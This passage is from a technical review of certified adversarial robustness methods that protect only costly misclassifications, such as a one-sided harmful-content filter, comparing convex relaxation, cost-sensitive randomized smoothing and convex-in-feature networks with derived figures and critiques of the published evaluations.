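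Zhang and Evans then trained a separate network for each cost matrix. On tasks whose matrix contained only zeros and ones, classification error ranged from 2.49 to 3.52 per cent on MNIST and from 24.80 to 31.55 per cent on CIFAR-10. The table gives a selection of the results. "Uncertified" is the share of images from the costly classes that had no certificate.

| Costly changes | Pairs, out of 90 | Classification error, new loss | Uncertified, baseline | Uncertified, new loss |
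|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 1 | 3.00% | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit to 1 | 9 | 3.29% | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: 8 to any other digit | 9 | 3.37% | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 3.34% | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST: odd digit to any other digit | 45 | 3.30% | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog to bird | 1 | 27.88% | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: any other class to ship | 9 | 24.80% | 9.42% | 3.06% |
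| CIFAR-10: truck to any other class | 9 | 31.55% | 35.60% | 15.40% |
| CIFAR-10: animal to vehicle | 24 | 26.65% | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicle to animal | 24 | 27.60% | 12.07% | 8.00% |

Some of the large relative improvements are based on very few images. For changes from 0 to 2 on MNIST, the uncertified share fell from 0.92 to 0.31 per cent, or from nine images to three.

The animal-to-vehicle task is the closest to a one-sided filter, with animals standing in for harmful inputs. Of the 6,000 animal images in the test set, about 1,000 lacked a certificate under the baseline and 445 under the new loss. The network trained with the new loss also classified 515 more of the 10,000 unaltered images correctly than the baseline did.

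Neither figure directly measures how well a filter would perform. The classification error includes mistaking a cat for a dog, which would not matter in a filter that only separates animals from vehicles. The certificate is also stricter than such a filter needs, because it requires the cat score itself to exceed every vehicle score, even if the dog score is high enough for the filter to classify the image as an animal. The benign pass rate would here be the share of vehicles that the network recognizes as some kind of vehicle, which Zhang and Evans do not report.

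The accuracy gains on MNIST were small. An ordinary network misclassified 0.91 per cent of unaltered digits, so robust training had raised the baseline's error by about 2.5 percentage points. The best cost-sensitive network's error was 0.9 percentage points lower than the baseline's, but on a few tasks classification error rose slightly.

Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs. One MNIST matrix represents a check forger who gains by making a digit look larger, with a cost equal to the square of the difference between the two digits. The new loss reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while classification error rose from 3.39 to 3.47 per cent. On CIFAR-10, they made changes from a vehicle to an animal ten times as costly as changes from one vehicle to another. The robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095, and classification error fell from 31.80 to 26.19 per cent.

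The paper's appendix tests whether a defender could replace robust training with ordinary cost-sensitive learning, which penalizes high-cost mistakes on unaltered inputs. With a similar forgery matrix, this reduced the average cost of ordinary mistakes from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197. That is the highest value the matrix allows on this test set, so neither the ordinary network nor the ordinary cost-sensitive one had a certificate against any costly change. The alternative from the ten-feature example, ordinary weights with a lower threshold, was therefore not available with this network and this bounding method.

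### How much of the accuracy came from the cost matrix

Zhang and Evans restricted the robust term to costly pairs and also added an ordinary accuracy term, which the baseline lacks, with a tuned weight. The second change alone could reduce classification error, and it was a large change. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so the $\alpha$ of 0.1 in the animal-to-vehicle task gave the two terms equal weight for an animal image and left only the ordinary term for vehicle images.

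A simple control would separate the two effects by training with a tuned $\alpha$ and every off-diagonal entry of the cost matrix set to 1. The robust term then becomes Wong and Kolter's loss, apart from a constant factor when the classes are of equal size, so the results would show what the ordinary term achieves without cost-sensitivity. Zhang and Evans do not report this control in the main text or the appendices, and Xin and colleagues do not include it in their main results.

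The tuning also favoured the new loss. On MNIST, Zhang and Evans tried five widely spaced values of $\alpha$ for each task, then up to seven around the best one. Among the networks with a classification error below 4 per cent on held-out images, they kept the one with the lowest uncertified share for that task. The baseline had no such weight to tune, and they selected its best version by its robust error over all 90 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the limit on classification error was 35 per cent. The procedure capped classification error on both datasets but did not minimise it, so the differences in accuracy are by-products of selecting for certified robustness.

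However, Zhang and Evans reproduced the baseline reasonably well. Their classification error was 31.80 per cent, close to the 31.28 per cent that *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reported for the same network design and budget.

The cost matrix probably explains much of the fall in uncertified images. All the cost-sensitive networks had the ordinary term, yet the uncertified share fell by 90 per cent when only changes from 4 to 9 were costly and by 31 per cent when all changes from odd digits were. The ordinary term alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although $\alpha$ also differed between tasks. The ordinary term may still have contributed. An unaltered image of an animal that the network mistakes for a vehicle counts as uncertified, and better ordinary accuracy removes some of those cases.

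The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 is much harder to attribute. Part or even most of the 5.15 points in the animal-to-vehicle task could come from the ordinary term. Later research on symmetric certificates gives reason for caution. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained many certified methods under equal conditions and found that the claimed advantage of newer algorithms dropped significantly once the older ones were well tuned. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing one tuned network per method can mislead, and instead compare the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy that each method can reach. Such a comparison for the animal-to-vehicle task would vary $\alpha$ for both the 24-pair matrix and the all-ones matrix, and compare the share of vehicles recognized at the same certified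 rate for animals.

### Why protecting fewer pairs is easier

The formula for $J_j$ contains a penalty equal to the budget times a sum over pixels, where each term is the absolute value of the sensitivity to that pixel of the bound on the margin against class $j$. This penalty corresponds to the penalty on the weights in the ten-feature example. To obtain certificates against class $j$, training has to make that margin less sensitive to the pixels. With all 90 pairs in the loss, it has to do this for every margin, including those needed to tell similar classes apart.

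Wong and colleagues observed that the penalty typically over-regularizes a network, so much that many of its filters and weights become exactly zero. This leaves unused capacity that could have improved accuracy. When only one pair of classes has a nonzero cost, the penalty applies to one margin on the images of one class, so training can use the rest of the network to improve accuracy.

The improvement depends on which pairs are costly as well as how many there are. Protecting the nine other digits from being changed to "1" reduced the uncertified share by 94 per cent, but protecting the ten most vulnerable pairs, which were the hardest to certify to begin with, reduced it by only 37 per cent. When all the costly changes lead to the same verdict, training can also lower the score for that verdict on every input, so that the network gives it less often. Some genuine 1s would then go unrecognized,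 much as a lower threshold makes a filter block more benign inputs. This would barely change the overall classification error, which averages over ten digits, and Zhang and Evans do not give the error for each digit. Their results therefore don't rule out that some of the improvement came from moving along a trade-off curve between false 1s and missed 1s.

A two-class filter has less to gain from a sparse cost matrix, since a one-sided guarantee removes only one of its two costly pairs. In that respect it resembles the MNIST tasks in which half of the pairs were costly. In those tasks, the uncertified share fell by 31 per cent for odd digits and 28 per cent for even ones. The filter also has a single margin, the harmful score minus the benign score, so training cannot protect one margin and leave others free, but it can stop penalizing that margin's sensitivity around benign inputs.

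### Why the networks stayed small

This method requires extra computation during training and certification. The trained network processes each input in one ordinary forward pass, so the certificate does not slow the filter.

During training, however, the method needs the limits $\ell$ and $u$ for every unit. Computing them exactly takes a pass through the network for each pixel and for each unit whose range includes zero, so the total computation grows with the square of the network's size. Wong and Kolter needed about five hours to train their small MNIST network, using between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The cost matrix saves little computation for an image whose class has costly changes, because the limits don't depend on which wrong classes matter. Images from classes with no costly changes need no bounds, so training a one-sided filter could skip the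 bounds for benign data. Zhang and Evans do not report training times that would show this saving.

Wong and colleagues estimated the most computationally demanding sums from a few dozen random projections, so computation grew only in proportion to network size. Training their large CIFAR-10 network, with 62,464 hidden units, took 466 seconds per pass through the data. Zhang and Evans used these estimates for CIFAR-10 but kept the exact computation for MNIST, where the estimates slightly reduced performance. Perturbation budgets also stayed small. At 8/255, four times the budget in the animal-to-vehicle task, Wong and colleagues' large network misclassified 80.56 per cent of unaltered images.

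### What replaced convex relaxation

Interval bound propagation, which replaced the convex relaxation in training, gives looser bounds. It records only the lowest and highest value of each unit and passes those ranges from layer to layer, ignoring that units depend on the same input. In the toy network, it combines the lowest output of one unit (0) with the highest output of the other (1.5), although no input produces both, and gets a bound of −0.6.

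Training compensates for this, because a network trained on interval bounds develops weights for which those bounds are fairly tight. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way for a budget of 0.3. Interval bounds left 10.68 per cent of the test images uncertified, whereas Wong and Kolter's method left 97.77 per cent uncertified on the same network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that training with linear relaxations over-regularizes networks at larger budgets, since the weights stopped growing or even shrank. Their method, CROWN-IBP, combines interval bounds with a tighter linear bound and reduced the uncertified share at that budget to 7.02 per cent. On a small network, Wong and Kolter's approach was eight times slower and needed four times the memory. CROWN-IBP also adds an ordinary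 accuracy term to the loss, as Zhang and Evans had done, so the developer can trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best current methods for this kind of training still rely on interval bounds. Several of them combine the certified loss with a loss on attacked images, and developers then certify the finished network with slower but more exact tools. The networks are still small, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network with the same CIFAR-10 budgets, 2/255 and 8/255, that Wong and colleagues used in 2018. These methods do not distinguish between classes, but a cost matrix would fit into their losses in much the same way, since they also compute a lower bound on each margin. Xin and colleagues instead used randomized smoothing for cost-sensitive certification, which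 works on larger networks and outperformed Zhang and Evans's method in a direct comparison on CIFAR-10.

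## Cost-sensitive randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate depends only on how often each label appears, so the method doesn't need to track the units inside the network and also works for large networks. Xin and colleagues added a cost matrix to this procedure in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. For a filter with only two labels, their certificate is the same as the standard one, so any advantage has to come from how they train the network.

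### From vote shares to a radius

Suppose the noise on each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy of the input label $k$. Label $A$ has the highest probability and label $B$ the second highest. The attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance $r$, and the defender needs to know how far $p_A$ can fall.

The noisy copies of the original and of the altered input follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose centres are $r$ apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, $p_A$ falls furthest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's direction, separates the copies labelled $A$ from the rest. That boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input. Moving a distance $r$ towards it leaves label $A$ with a share of at least

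$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big).$$

By the same argument, the share of label $B$ rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. Label $A$ stays ahead until the two are equal, at

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big].$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this formula in 2019. With only two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network flags 95 per cent of an upload's noisy copies, the radius is 0.82.

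The formula uses no information about the network except the shares, a property that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls black-box. But an ordinary network often misclassifies noisy images and yields few useful certificates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that developers therefore usually train the network on noisy data, which takes more computation and lowers accuracy on clean images.

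### When the runner-up is harmless

The standard radius protects label $A$ against every rival. With a cost matrix, some rivals don't matter. Let $y$ be the true class and $\Omega_y$ the set of wrong verdicts that carry a cost. Xin and colleagues define a group radius, which covers all the costly verdicts together, and a pair radius, which covers a single costly verdict $j$:

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k \in \Omega_y} p_k\big)\Big], \qquad r_{\text{pair}}(j) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\big].$$

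Suppose a platform sorts uploads into violence, nudity and benign, and blocks the first two. For one violent image, the shares are 60 per cent violence, 35 per cent nudity and 5 per cent benign, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The standard radius compares violence with nudity:

$$0.25\,[0.253 - (-0.385)] \approx 0.16.$$

Mistaking violence for nudity costs nothing, because the platform blocks the image anyway. The only costly verdict is benign, so the group and pair radii are both

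$$0.25\,[0.253 - (-1.645)] \approx 0.47.$$

The new definition makes the certified radius nearly three times as large for the same network and image. With a budget of 0.3, the image counts as certified under the new definition but not under the old one.

The platform could also add the two harmful shares together and treat the filter as having two labels. The harmful share is then 95 per cent and the radius 0.82, which is larger still. But this changes which uploads the filter blocks. An upload with shares of 45 per cent benign, 30 per cent violence and 25 per cent nudity passes when the three shares are counted separately, and is blocked when the harmful ones are added together. The cost-sensitive radius is therefore most useful for a filter that has to identify the kind of harm as well as block it.

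An earlier version of the work, *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Backes and Zhang, 2023), treats misclassified inputs differently by starting from the largest share of any class instead of the true class's share. A violent image that the network labels as nudity can then still be certified against being labeled benign. The conference version sets the radius of every misclassified input to zero, which is stricter than necessary for a filter that blocks both kinds of harm.

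### Estimating the shares from a sample

Nobody can classify an unlimited number of copies, so the shares have to come from a sample. The algorithm first classifies a small batch of noisy copies to guess the top label, then a larger batch of $n$ copies to estimate the shares. The defender chooses an error rate $\alpha$, the accepted chance that a reported radius is too large. From the second batch, the algorithm computes two estimates:

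1. The standard estimate uses only a lower confidence bound on the top label's share, at level $1-\alpha$. It assumes that all remaining copies belong to a single rival, so the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ of that bound.
2. The cost-sensitive estimate splits the error rate. It uses a lower bound on the top label's share at level $1-\alpha/2$ and an upper bound on the share of each costly label at level $1-\alpha/(2|\Omega_y|)$, where $|\Omega_y|$ is the number of costly labels. The largest of these upper bounds takes the place of the rival's share.

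The algorithm returns the larger of the two estimates, or abstains if neither is positive. For the violent image, 10,000 copies might split into 6,000 labeled violent, 3,500 labeled nudity and 500 labeled benign. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the standard estimate is about 0.11 and the cost-sensitive one about 0.45. The standard estimate is below the exact value of 0.16 mainly because it counts the benign copies as nudity too.

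Because the standard estimate does not split $\alpha$, it can be the larger one when the runner-up is costly and has nearly all the remaining copies. Xin and colleagues found this in fewer than 20 per cent of cases across their cost matrices. They prove that each cost-sensitive estimate is valid with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof does not cover choosing the larger estimate after counting the votes, which by a union bound could raise the chance of error to as much as $1.5\alpha$. This makes little practical difference when $\alpha$ is small.

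Separate bounds for the top two labels are fairly common in standard smoothing, and *Position* (2025) writes the general formula that way. The upper bound over a chosen set of labels is new. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes partitioning the classes, when there are many, as another way to improve the confidence intervals.

Sampling slows certification considerably. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and his co-authors used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which amounts to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. That is about 108 seconds of GPU time per image. An operator who tests a one-sided filter can skip this sampling for benign images. But in everyday use, nobody knows in advance which uploads are benign, so the filter has to classify enough noisy copies of each one to determine the majority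 vote. One-sided certification therefore doesn't by itself make a smoothed filter faster.

### Two labels leave the radius unchanged

Theorem 4.2 of the conference paper puts the three radii in order. For a correctly classified input and any costly verdict $j$,

$$r \le r_{\text{group}} \le r_{\text{pair}}(j),$$

and the first two are equal when every wrong verdict is costly. The proof is short, because the three formulas differ only in the rival's share. The largest share among all wrong labels is at least as large as the largest among the costly ones, which in turn is at least as large as the share of any single costly label.

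A two-label filter can misclassify a harmful input only as benign, and that error is costly, so the input's cost-sensitive radius equals its standard radius. Dropping the guarantee for benign inputs reduces the number of inputs that need certificates but does not change the radius of any harmful input.

With two labels, the sampling algorithm also always returns the standard radius. The upper bound on the benign share is one minus the lower bound on the harmful share at the same confidence level. The cost-sensitive estimate is therefore the standard estimate computed at the stricter level $1-\alpha/2$, and it can never exceed the standard estimate at the original level.

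A defender can increase the radii of harmful inputs by changing the vote needed to flag an upload. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) defines the certified radius for binary classifiers with an adjustable threshold $\tau$ in place of one half. For Gaussian noise, the radius of a flagged input becomes

$$r = \sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big],$$

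where $p$ is the harmful share. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an image with a harmful share of 80 per cent has a radius of 0.42 at a threshold of one half and 0.84 at a threshold of 20 per cent. The lower threshold also blocks every benign image with a harmful share between 20 and 50 per cent. As with a score threshold, this only moves the filter along its trade-off curve.

The Gaussian examples give some reason to expect only a small improvement from one-sided training. Gaussian smoothing certifies Euclidean distances, and in the examples with a Euclidean budget, the best one-sided and symmetric filters differed only in their thresholds. Real images are not Gaussian, so this result does not rule out a gain from one-sided training.

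### A loss with two thresholds

Xin and colleagues' training method, Margin-CS, builds on MACER, which trains a network to enlarge the certified radii of correctly classified inputs and treats all classes alike. Margin-CS enlarges the radii to different degrees for sensitive classes and for the others, which the paper calls normal.

Vote counts change in jumps, so training cannot follow their slope. The method replaces them with the network's average predicted probabilities over a few noisy copies, which gives a smooth estimate of each radius. It then applies the margin loss

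$$\mathcal{L}_M(v; \gamma) = \gamma - v \ \text{ if } 0 \le v \le \gamma, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $v$ is the estimated radius. An input with a negative radius adds nothing to this loss, since the network already misclassifies it, and neither does one whose radius exceeds $\gamma$. Between the two, the loss falls at the same rate everywhere. The threshold $\gamma$ therefore determines which inputs the training still tries to improve, while a separate weight sets how hard it tries.

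The full objective has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{cross-entropy on noisy copies}]}_{\text{all inputs}} + \lambda_1 \bigg( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}_M(r_{\text{group}}; \gamma_1)]}_{\text{normal inputs}} + \lambda_2\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\sum_{j \in \Omega_y} C_{yj}\,\mathcal{L}_M(r_{\text{pair}}(j); \gamma_2)\Big]}_{\text{sensitive inputs}} \bigg).$$

Xin and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 3. Because $\lambda_1$ multiplies both terms, the normal term has a weight of 3 and the sensitive term a weight of 9. The thresholds are $\gamma_1 = 4$ for normal inputs and $\gamma_2 = 16$ for sensitive ones, so training continues to enlarge the radii of sensitive inputs after it has stopped for normal ones. The method is not purely one-sided, because the normal term still trains the network to be robust on normal inputs. A developer who wanted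 a strictly one-sided version would remove that term.

### Separating the count from the training

The main tests on CIFAR-10 use a 56-layer network, with the noise level and the Euclidean budget both set to 0.5. In three of the four tasks, the sensitive class is "cat", one of the classes that an ordinary network is least accurate on. The costly errors are labelling a cat as any of the nine other classes in the first task, as a bird, deer or dog in the second, and only as a dog in the third. The table gives the share of cat images with a certificate. Accuracy is from the first task and hardly varies between the three.

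| Training method | Accuracy | Certified against all nine | Certified against three | Certified against dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (noisy images only) | 65.4% | 22.3% | 33.6% | 50.4% |
| SmoothMix | 65.7% | 17.2% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| SmoothAdv (attacked images) | 66.9% | 27.1% | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| Gaussian, reweighted | 64.2% | 50.6% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
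| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 66.1% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

The first row shows the effect of the certificate alone. The Gaussian method ignores the cost matrix, so its training is the same for all three tasks, as are the 1,000 cat test images. The certified share still rises from 22.3 to 50.4 per cent when the only costly mistake is classifying a cat as a dog. That 28-point gain comes from the narrower requirement, not from a better filter. Training with Margin-CS adds another 42 points.

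A two-label filter resembles the first task, where every wrong verdict is costly and the standard certificate applies. The rise from 27.3 per cent with MACER to 54.8 per cent with Margin-CS therefore comes from training. Overall accuracy also rises, from 65.9 to 67.5 per cent.

Most of that improvement is possible without the margin loss. The reweighted methods only give sensitive images more weight in an existing loss, and reweighted SmoothAdv reaches 53.5 per cent at an accuracy of 66.1 per cent. Xin and colleagues report that a weight of 1.1, against 1 for the other images, worked best in nearly all cases. It is surprising that such a small change would more than double the certified share of the Gaussian method.

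In this task, Margin-CS's remaining lead of 1.3 points over reweighted SmoothAdv is too small to be reliable. Tables in the appendix give certified shares of 51 and 58.3 per cent, with accuracies of 67 and 66.1 per cent, for what appear to be the same Margin-CS settings. That 7.3-point difference in certified share is much larger than the lead. With dog as the only costly verdict, the lead is 12 points and more convincing.

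The appendix also shows how the certified share trades off against accuracy. When Xin and colleagues raised both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 3, the certified share of cats rose from 22 to 51 per cent and accuracy fell only from 69 to 67 per cent. With both at 6, the share reached 81 per cent but accuracy dropped to 58 per cent. Lowering $\gamma_1$, the threshold for normal inputs, from 8 to 2 with $\gamma_2$ at 16 also raised the certified share, from 46.3 to 70.5 per cent, and lowered accuracy from 64.5 to 63.0 per cent.

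Overall accuracy also fell in the main comparison on ImageNet. Margin-CS certified 84 per cent of the street-sign images, compared with 70 per cent for the best unadapted method, but its overall accuracy was 53.4 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so the gain for street signs is seven images.

### More cats recognized, more dogs called cats

Overall accuracy can hide a shift in errors from one class to another. Xin and colleagues compare the errors of MACER and Margin-CS class by class for the task with nine costly verdicts. On unaltered images, the error rate for cats fell from 40.1 per cent with MACER to 11.1 per cent with Margin-CS, but the share of dogs classified correctly also fell, from 69.0 to 46.5 per cent. Margin-CS mislabelled 44.3 per cent of dogs as cats, up from 13.6 per cent with MACER, while other mistakes on dogs fell from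 17.4 to 9.2 per cent.

If cats stand for harmful images and the other nine classes for benign ones, Margin-CS flagged 443 benign dog images and MACER flagged 136. The test set has 9,000 benign images, so Margin-CS passed at most 95.1 per cent of them. The paper's text does not report how many images from the other eight classes were misclassified as cats. It describes the increase for dogs as acceptable as long as overall misclassification stays under control. An operator who blocks uploads might disagree, since the extra blocking would fall mostly on benign content that looks like harmful content.

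Lowering the vote threshold for "cat" would also make the network recognize more cats and mislabel more dogs as cats. A fair test would be to lower MACER's threshold until it certified 54.8 per cent of the cats, then count how many other images each network classified as cats. Xin and colleagues do not report this comparison. The proportion of recognized cats that also had a certificate rose from about 46 per cent to about 62 per cent, which is some evidence of a gain beyond what a lower threshold would produce. But a lower threshold would also increase the radii of cats that were already recognized.

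Other researchers try to improve the weakest class without choosing a cost matrix in advance. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives a bound on the worst class's error and adds a training penalty based on the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, the table of true classes against predicted ones. This suits a defender who wants even protection across classes, but a filter's operator may prefer certificates only for the harmful class.

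### The comparison with convex relaxation

Xin and colleagues also compared their method, Margin-CS, with Zhang and Evans's convex relaxation on CIFAR-10, using a Euclidean budget and noise level of 0.25 and treating cat-to-dog as the only costly misclassification. Margin-CS certified 93.5 per cent of cats at an overall accuracy of 80.9 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent at 61.2 per cent for Zhang and Evans's method.

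This is close to a matched comparison, and 20 points is a large difference, but it probably overstates the typical advantage. In a second task, with costs of 1, 1 and 10 for three wrong verdicts, the older method reached 78.0 per cent accuracy and Margin-CS 79.5 per cent. Their robust costs, where lower is better, were 2.78 and 2.39 respectively. In a third task, with costs of 1, 1 and 2, the accuracies were 73.9 and 79.5 per cent and the robust costs 1.70 and 0.93. The older method's result in the first task may reflect settings that heavily favoured robustness over accuracy.

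The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of one-sidedness, because both methods use a cost matrix. Part of the difference comes from smoothing itself. The Gaussian method, which ignores costs, had an accuracy of 79.3 per cent, although it certified only 67.4 per cent of cats. Convex relaxation gives a bound that is certain to hold and processes an input in one pass, whereas smoothing gives a bound that holds with high probability and needs many passes.

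### Skin lesions and the hidden false-positive rate

The test most like a safety filter uses HAM10k, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Calling a malignant lesion benign counts as ten times as bad as the reverse. Margin-CS had an accuracy of 83.2 per cent and certified 34.4 per cent of the sensitive images. It detected 41.3 per cent of the malignant lesions (its recall), and 52 per cent of the lesions it flagged were malignant (its precision).

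The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, but these figures and the share of malignant images are enough to estimate one. The paper lists 6,705 images of melanocytic nevi (moles), 1,099 of benign keratoses, 514 of basal cell carcinomas, 327 of actinic keratoses and 142 of vascular lesions. It lists dermatofibroma twice, with 1,113 and 115 images. One label must be a misprint, and the larger entry is presumably melanoma, which is otherwise missing. Xin and colleagues classify dermatofibroma and basal cell carcinoma as malignant. Counting both dermatofibroma entries makes 1,742 malignant images, or 17.4 per cent of the total. The paper gives no test split, but its accuracy, precision and recall together imply almost exactly the same share.

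Out of 1,000 test images, about 174 would then be malignant and 826 benign. At a recall of 41.3 per cent, the network detects 72 malignant lesions. A precision of 52 per cent means that it flags 138 images in total, of which 66 are benign. The false-positive rate is therefore 66 out of 826, or about 8 per cent, and the benign pass rate is about 92 per cent. The same calculation gives the last column for the other methods.

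| Training method | Accuracy | Recall | Certified malignant | Benign pass rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 97% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 95% |
| Gaussian, reweighted | 80.5% | 20.0% | 19.7% | 93% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% | 92% |

Accuracy is almost useless here, because a classifier that calls every lesion benign would score 82.6 per cent. Xin and colleagues also cite an unsmoothed classifier with 3.4 per cent precision and 39.3 per cent recall. Those two figures cannot both be right for this class balance, since the classifier would have to flag about twice as many images as there are. We therefore cannot use them to judge how much smoothing reduces performance.

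The 10:1 ratio does not affect the certified share. The paper defines an image as sensitive if any mistake on it has a cost, which at this ratio includes benign images. But no method's certified share exceeds its recall, so the share appears to cover only malignant images. The ratio does affect the training loss, where it gives malignant margins ten times the weight, and a separate robust cost score, which is 1.17 for Margin-CS and 1.41 for MACER. If that score is an average over all test images, uncertified malignant lesions account for about 1.14 of Margin-CS's 1.17. A method could therefore block noticeably more benign images with little effect on the score.

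The budget is also very small for images of this size. A Euclidean distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a 299 by 299 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about a quarter of a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. On CIFAR-10, the same distance changes each value by more than two steps.

Compared with MACER, Margin-CS certified 13 percentage points more of the malignant lesions and passed about 3 points fewer of the benign ones. Both methods certified roughly five in six of the malignant lesions they detected, so the gain comes from detecting more of them. Lowering MACER's threshold could have achieved some of this gain. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, as in the one-score example, MACER would detect about 32 per cent of malignant lesions at a benign pass rate of 92 per cent. On that rough estimate, 7 of the 16 points of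 extra recall come from moving the threshold and the other 9 from better training.

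## Classifiers convex in their features

Pfrommer and colleagues designed a network for a single sensitive class rather than adapting a symmetric method. Its score is a convex function of a set of features, so the slope at a flagged input is enough to bound the effect of any change. The certificate takes milliseconds to compute, but convexity limits what the network can learn.

### The network and its score

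A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A feature map $\varphi$, fixed in advance, turns the input $x$ into a list of features, and a convex network $g$ turns the features into a score. The filter flags the input if $g(\varphi(x)) > t$, where $t$ is a threshold.

The network is of a type that Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in 2017. With $z_0 = \varphi(x)$, its layers are

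$$z_l = \max(0,\; A_l z_{l-1} + C_l z_0 + b_l), \qquad g = A_L z_{L-1} + C_L z_0 + b_L,$$

and every weight in $A_2, \dots, A_L$ must be zero or positive. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does replacing negative values with zero, so the score is convex in the features however many layers there are. A negative weight would turn one of the bowls upside down. The weights $C_l$ can have either sign, because they connect the features directly to later layers and contribute only a linear term. During training, the developer resets any forbidden negative weights to zero.

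The feature map must have a known Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$, which limits how far the features can move for each unit of change in the input. For handwritten digits and malware, Pfrommer and colleagues used the raw pixels as features, so the constant is 1.

### From a tangent to a radius

The certificate works for three common measures of an attacker's change: the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) and the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$). For each measure, the dual norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which a linear function can fall per unit of change. This is the gradient's largest absolute entry for $\ell_1$, its Euclidean length for $\ell_2$ and the sum of its absolute entries for $\ell_\infty$.

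Let $\delta$ be the attacker's change and $\nabla g$ the gradient of the score at $\varphi(x)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} g(\varphi(x+\delta)) &\ge g(\varphi(x)) + \nabla g \cdot \big(\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\big) \\ &\ge g(\varphi(x)) - \|\nabla g\|_{*}\, \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\| \\ &\ge g(\varphi(x)) - \|\nabla g\|_{*}\, \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\, \|\delta\|. \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. The second uses the dual norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, and the third uses the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. The last expression stays above $t$, so the filter still flags the input, as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than

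$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x)) - t}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\, \|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_{*}}.$$

A ReLU network's score has kinks where its gradient is undefined. At a kink, the slope of any plane that touches the graph from below can be used in place of the gradient.

Suppose a filter computes the score $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ from two features and has a threshold of 0. It passes everything within a distance of 1 from the origin and flags everything outside. A harmful input at $(2,0)$ scores 3, and the gradient there is $(4,0)$, so the certified radius is $3/4 = 0.75$. The nearest input that passes is $(1,0)$, at a distance of 1. Each figure is the same in all three norms.

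The general Lipschitz bound, $(s(x)-t)/L$, would certify nothing here, because the score gets steeper without limit and so no finite $L$ exists. The tangent bound needs only the slope at the input, because an attacker who moves downhill on a convex function never meets a steeper slope further on. In the example, the slope falls from 4 at the harmful input to 2 at the boundary, so the certified radius is a quarter shorter than the true distance. The gap is larger for inputs further out. At $(4,0)$, the certified radius is 1.875 and the true distance is 3.

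A different convex score can produce the same boundary without this loss. If the score is the distance from the origin minus 1, its slope is 1 everywhere outside the circle, and the certificate at $(2,0)$ is exactly 1. The radius therefore depends on the score's shape, which is learned in training, as well as the boundary's location. For this reason, Pfrommer and colleagues add a penalty on steep gradients to the training objective.

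### Why convexity certifies only one class

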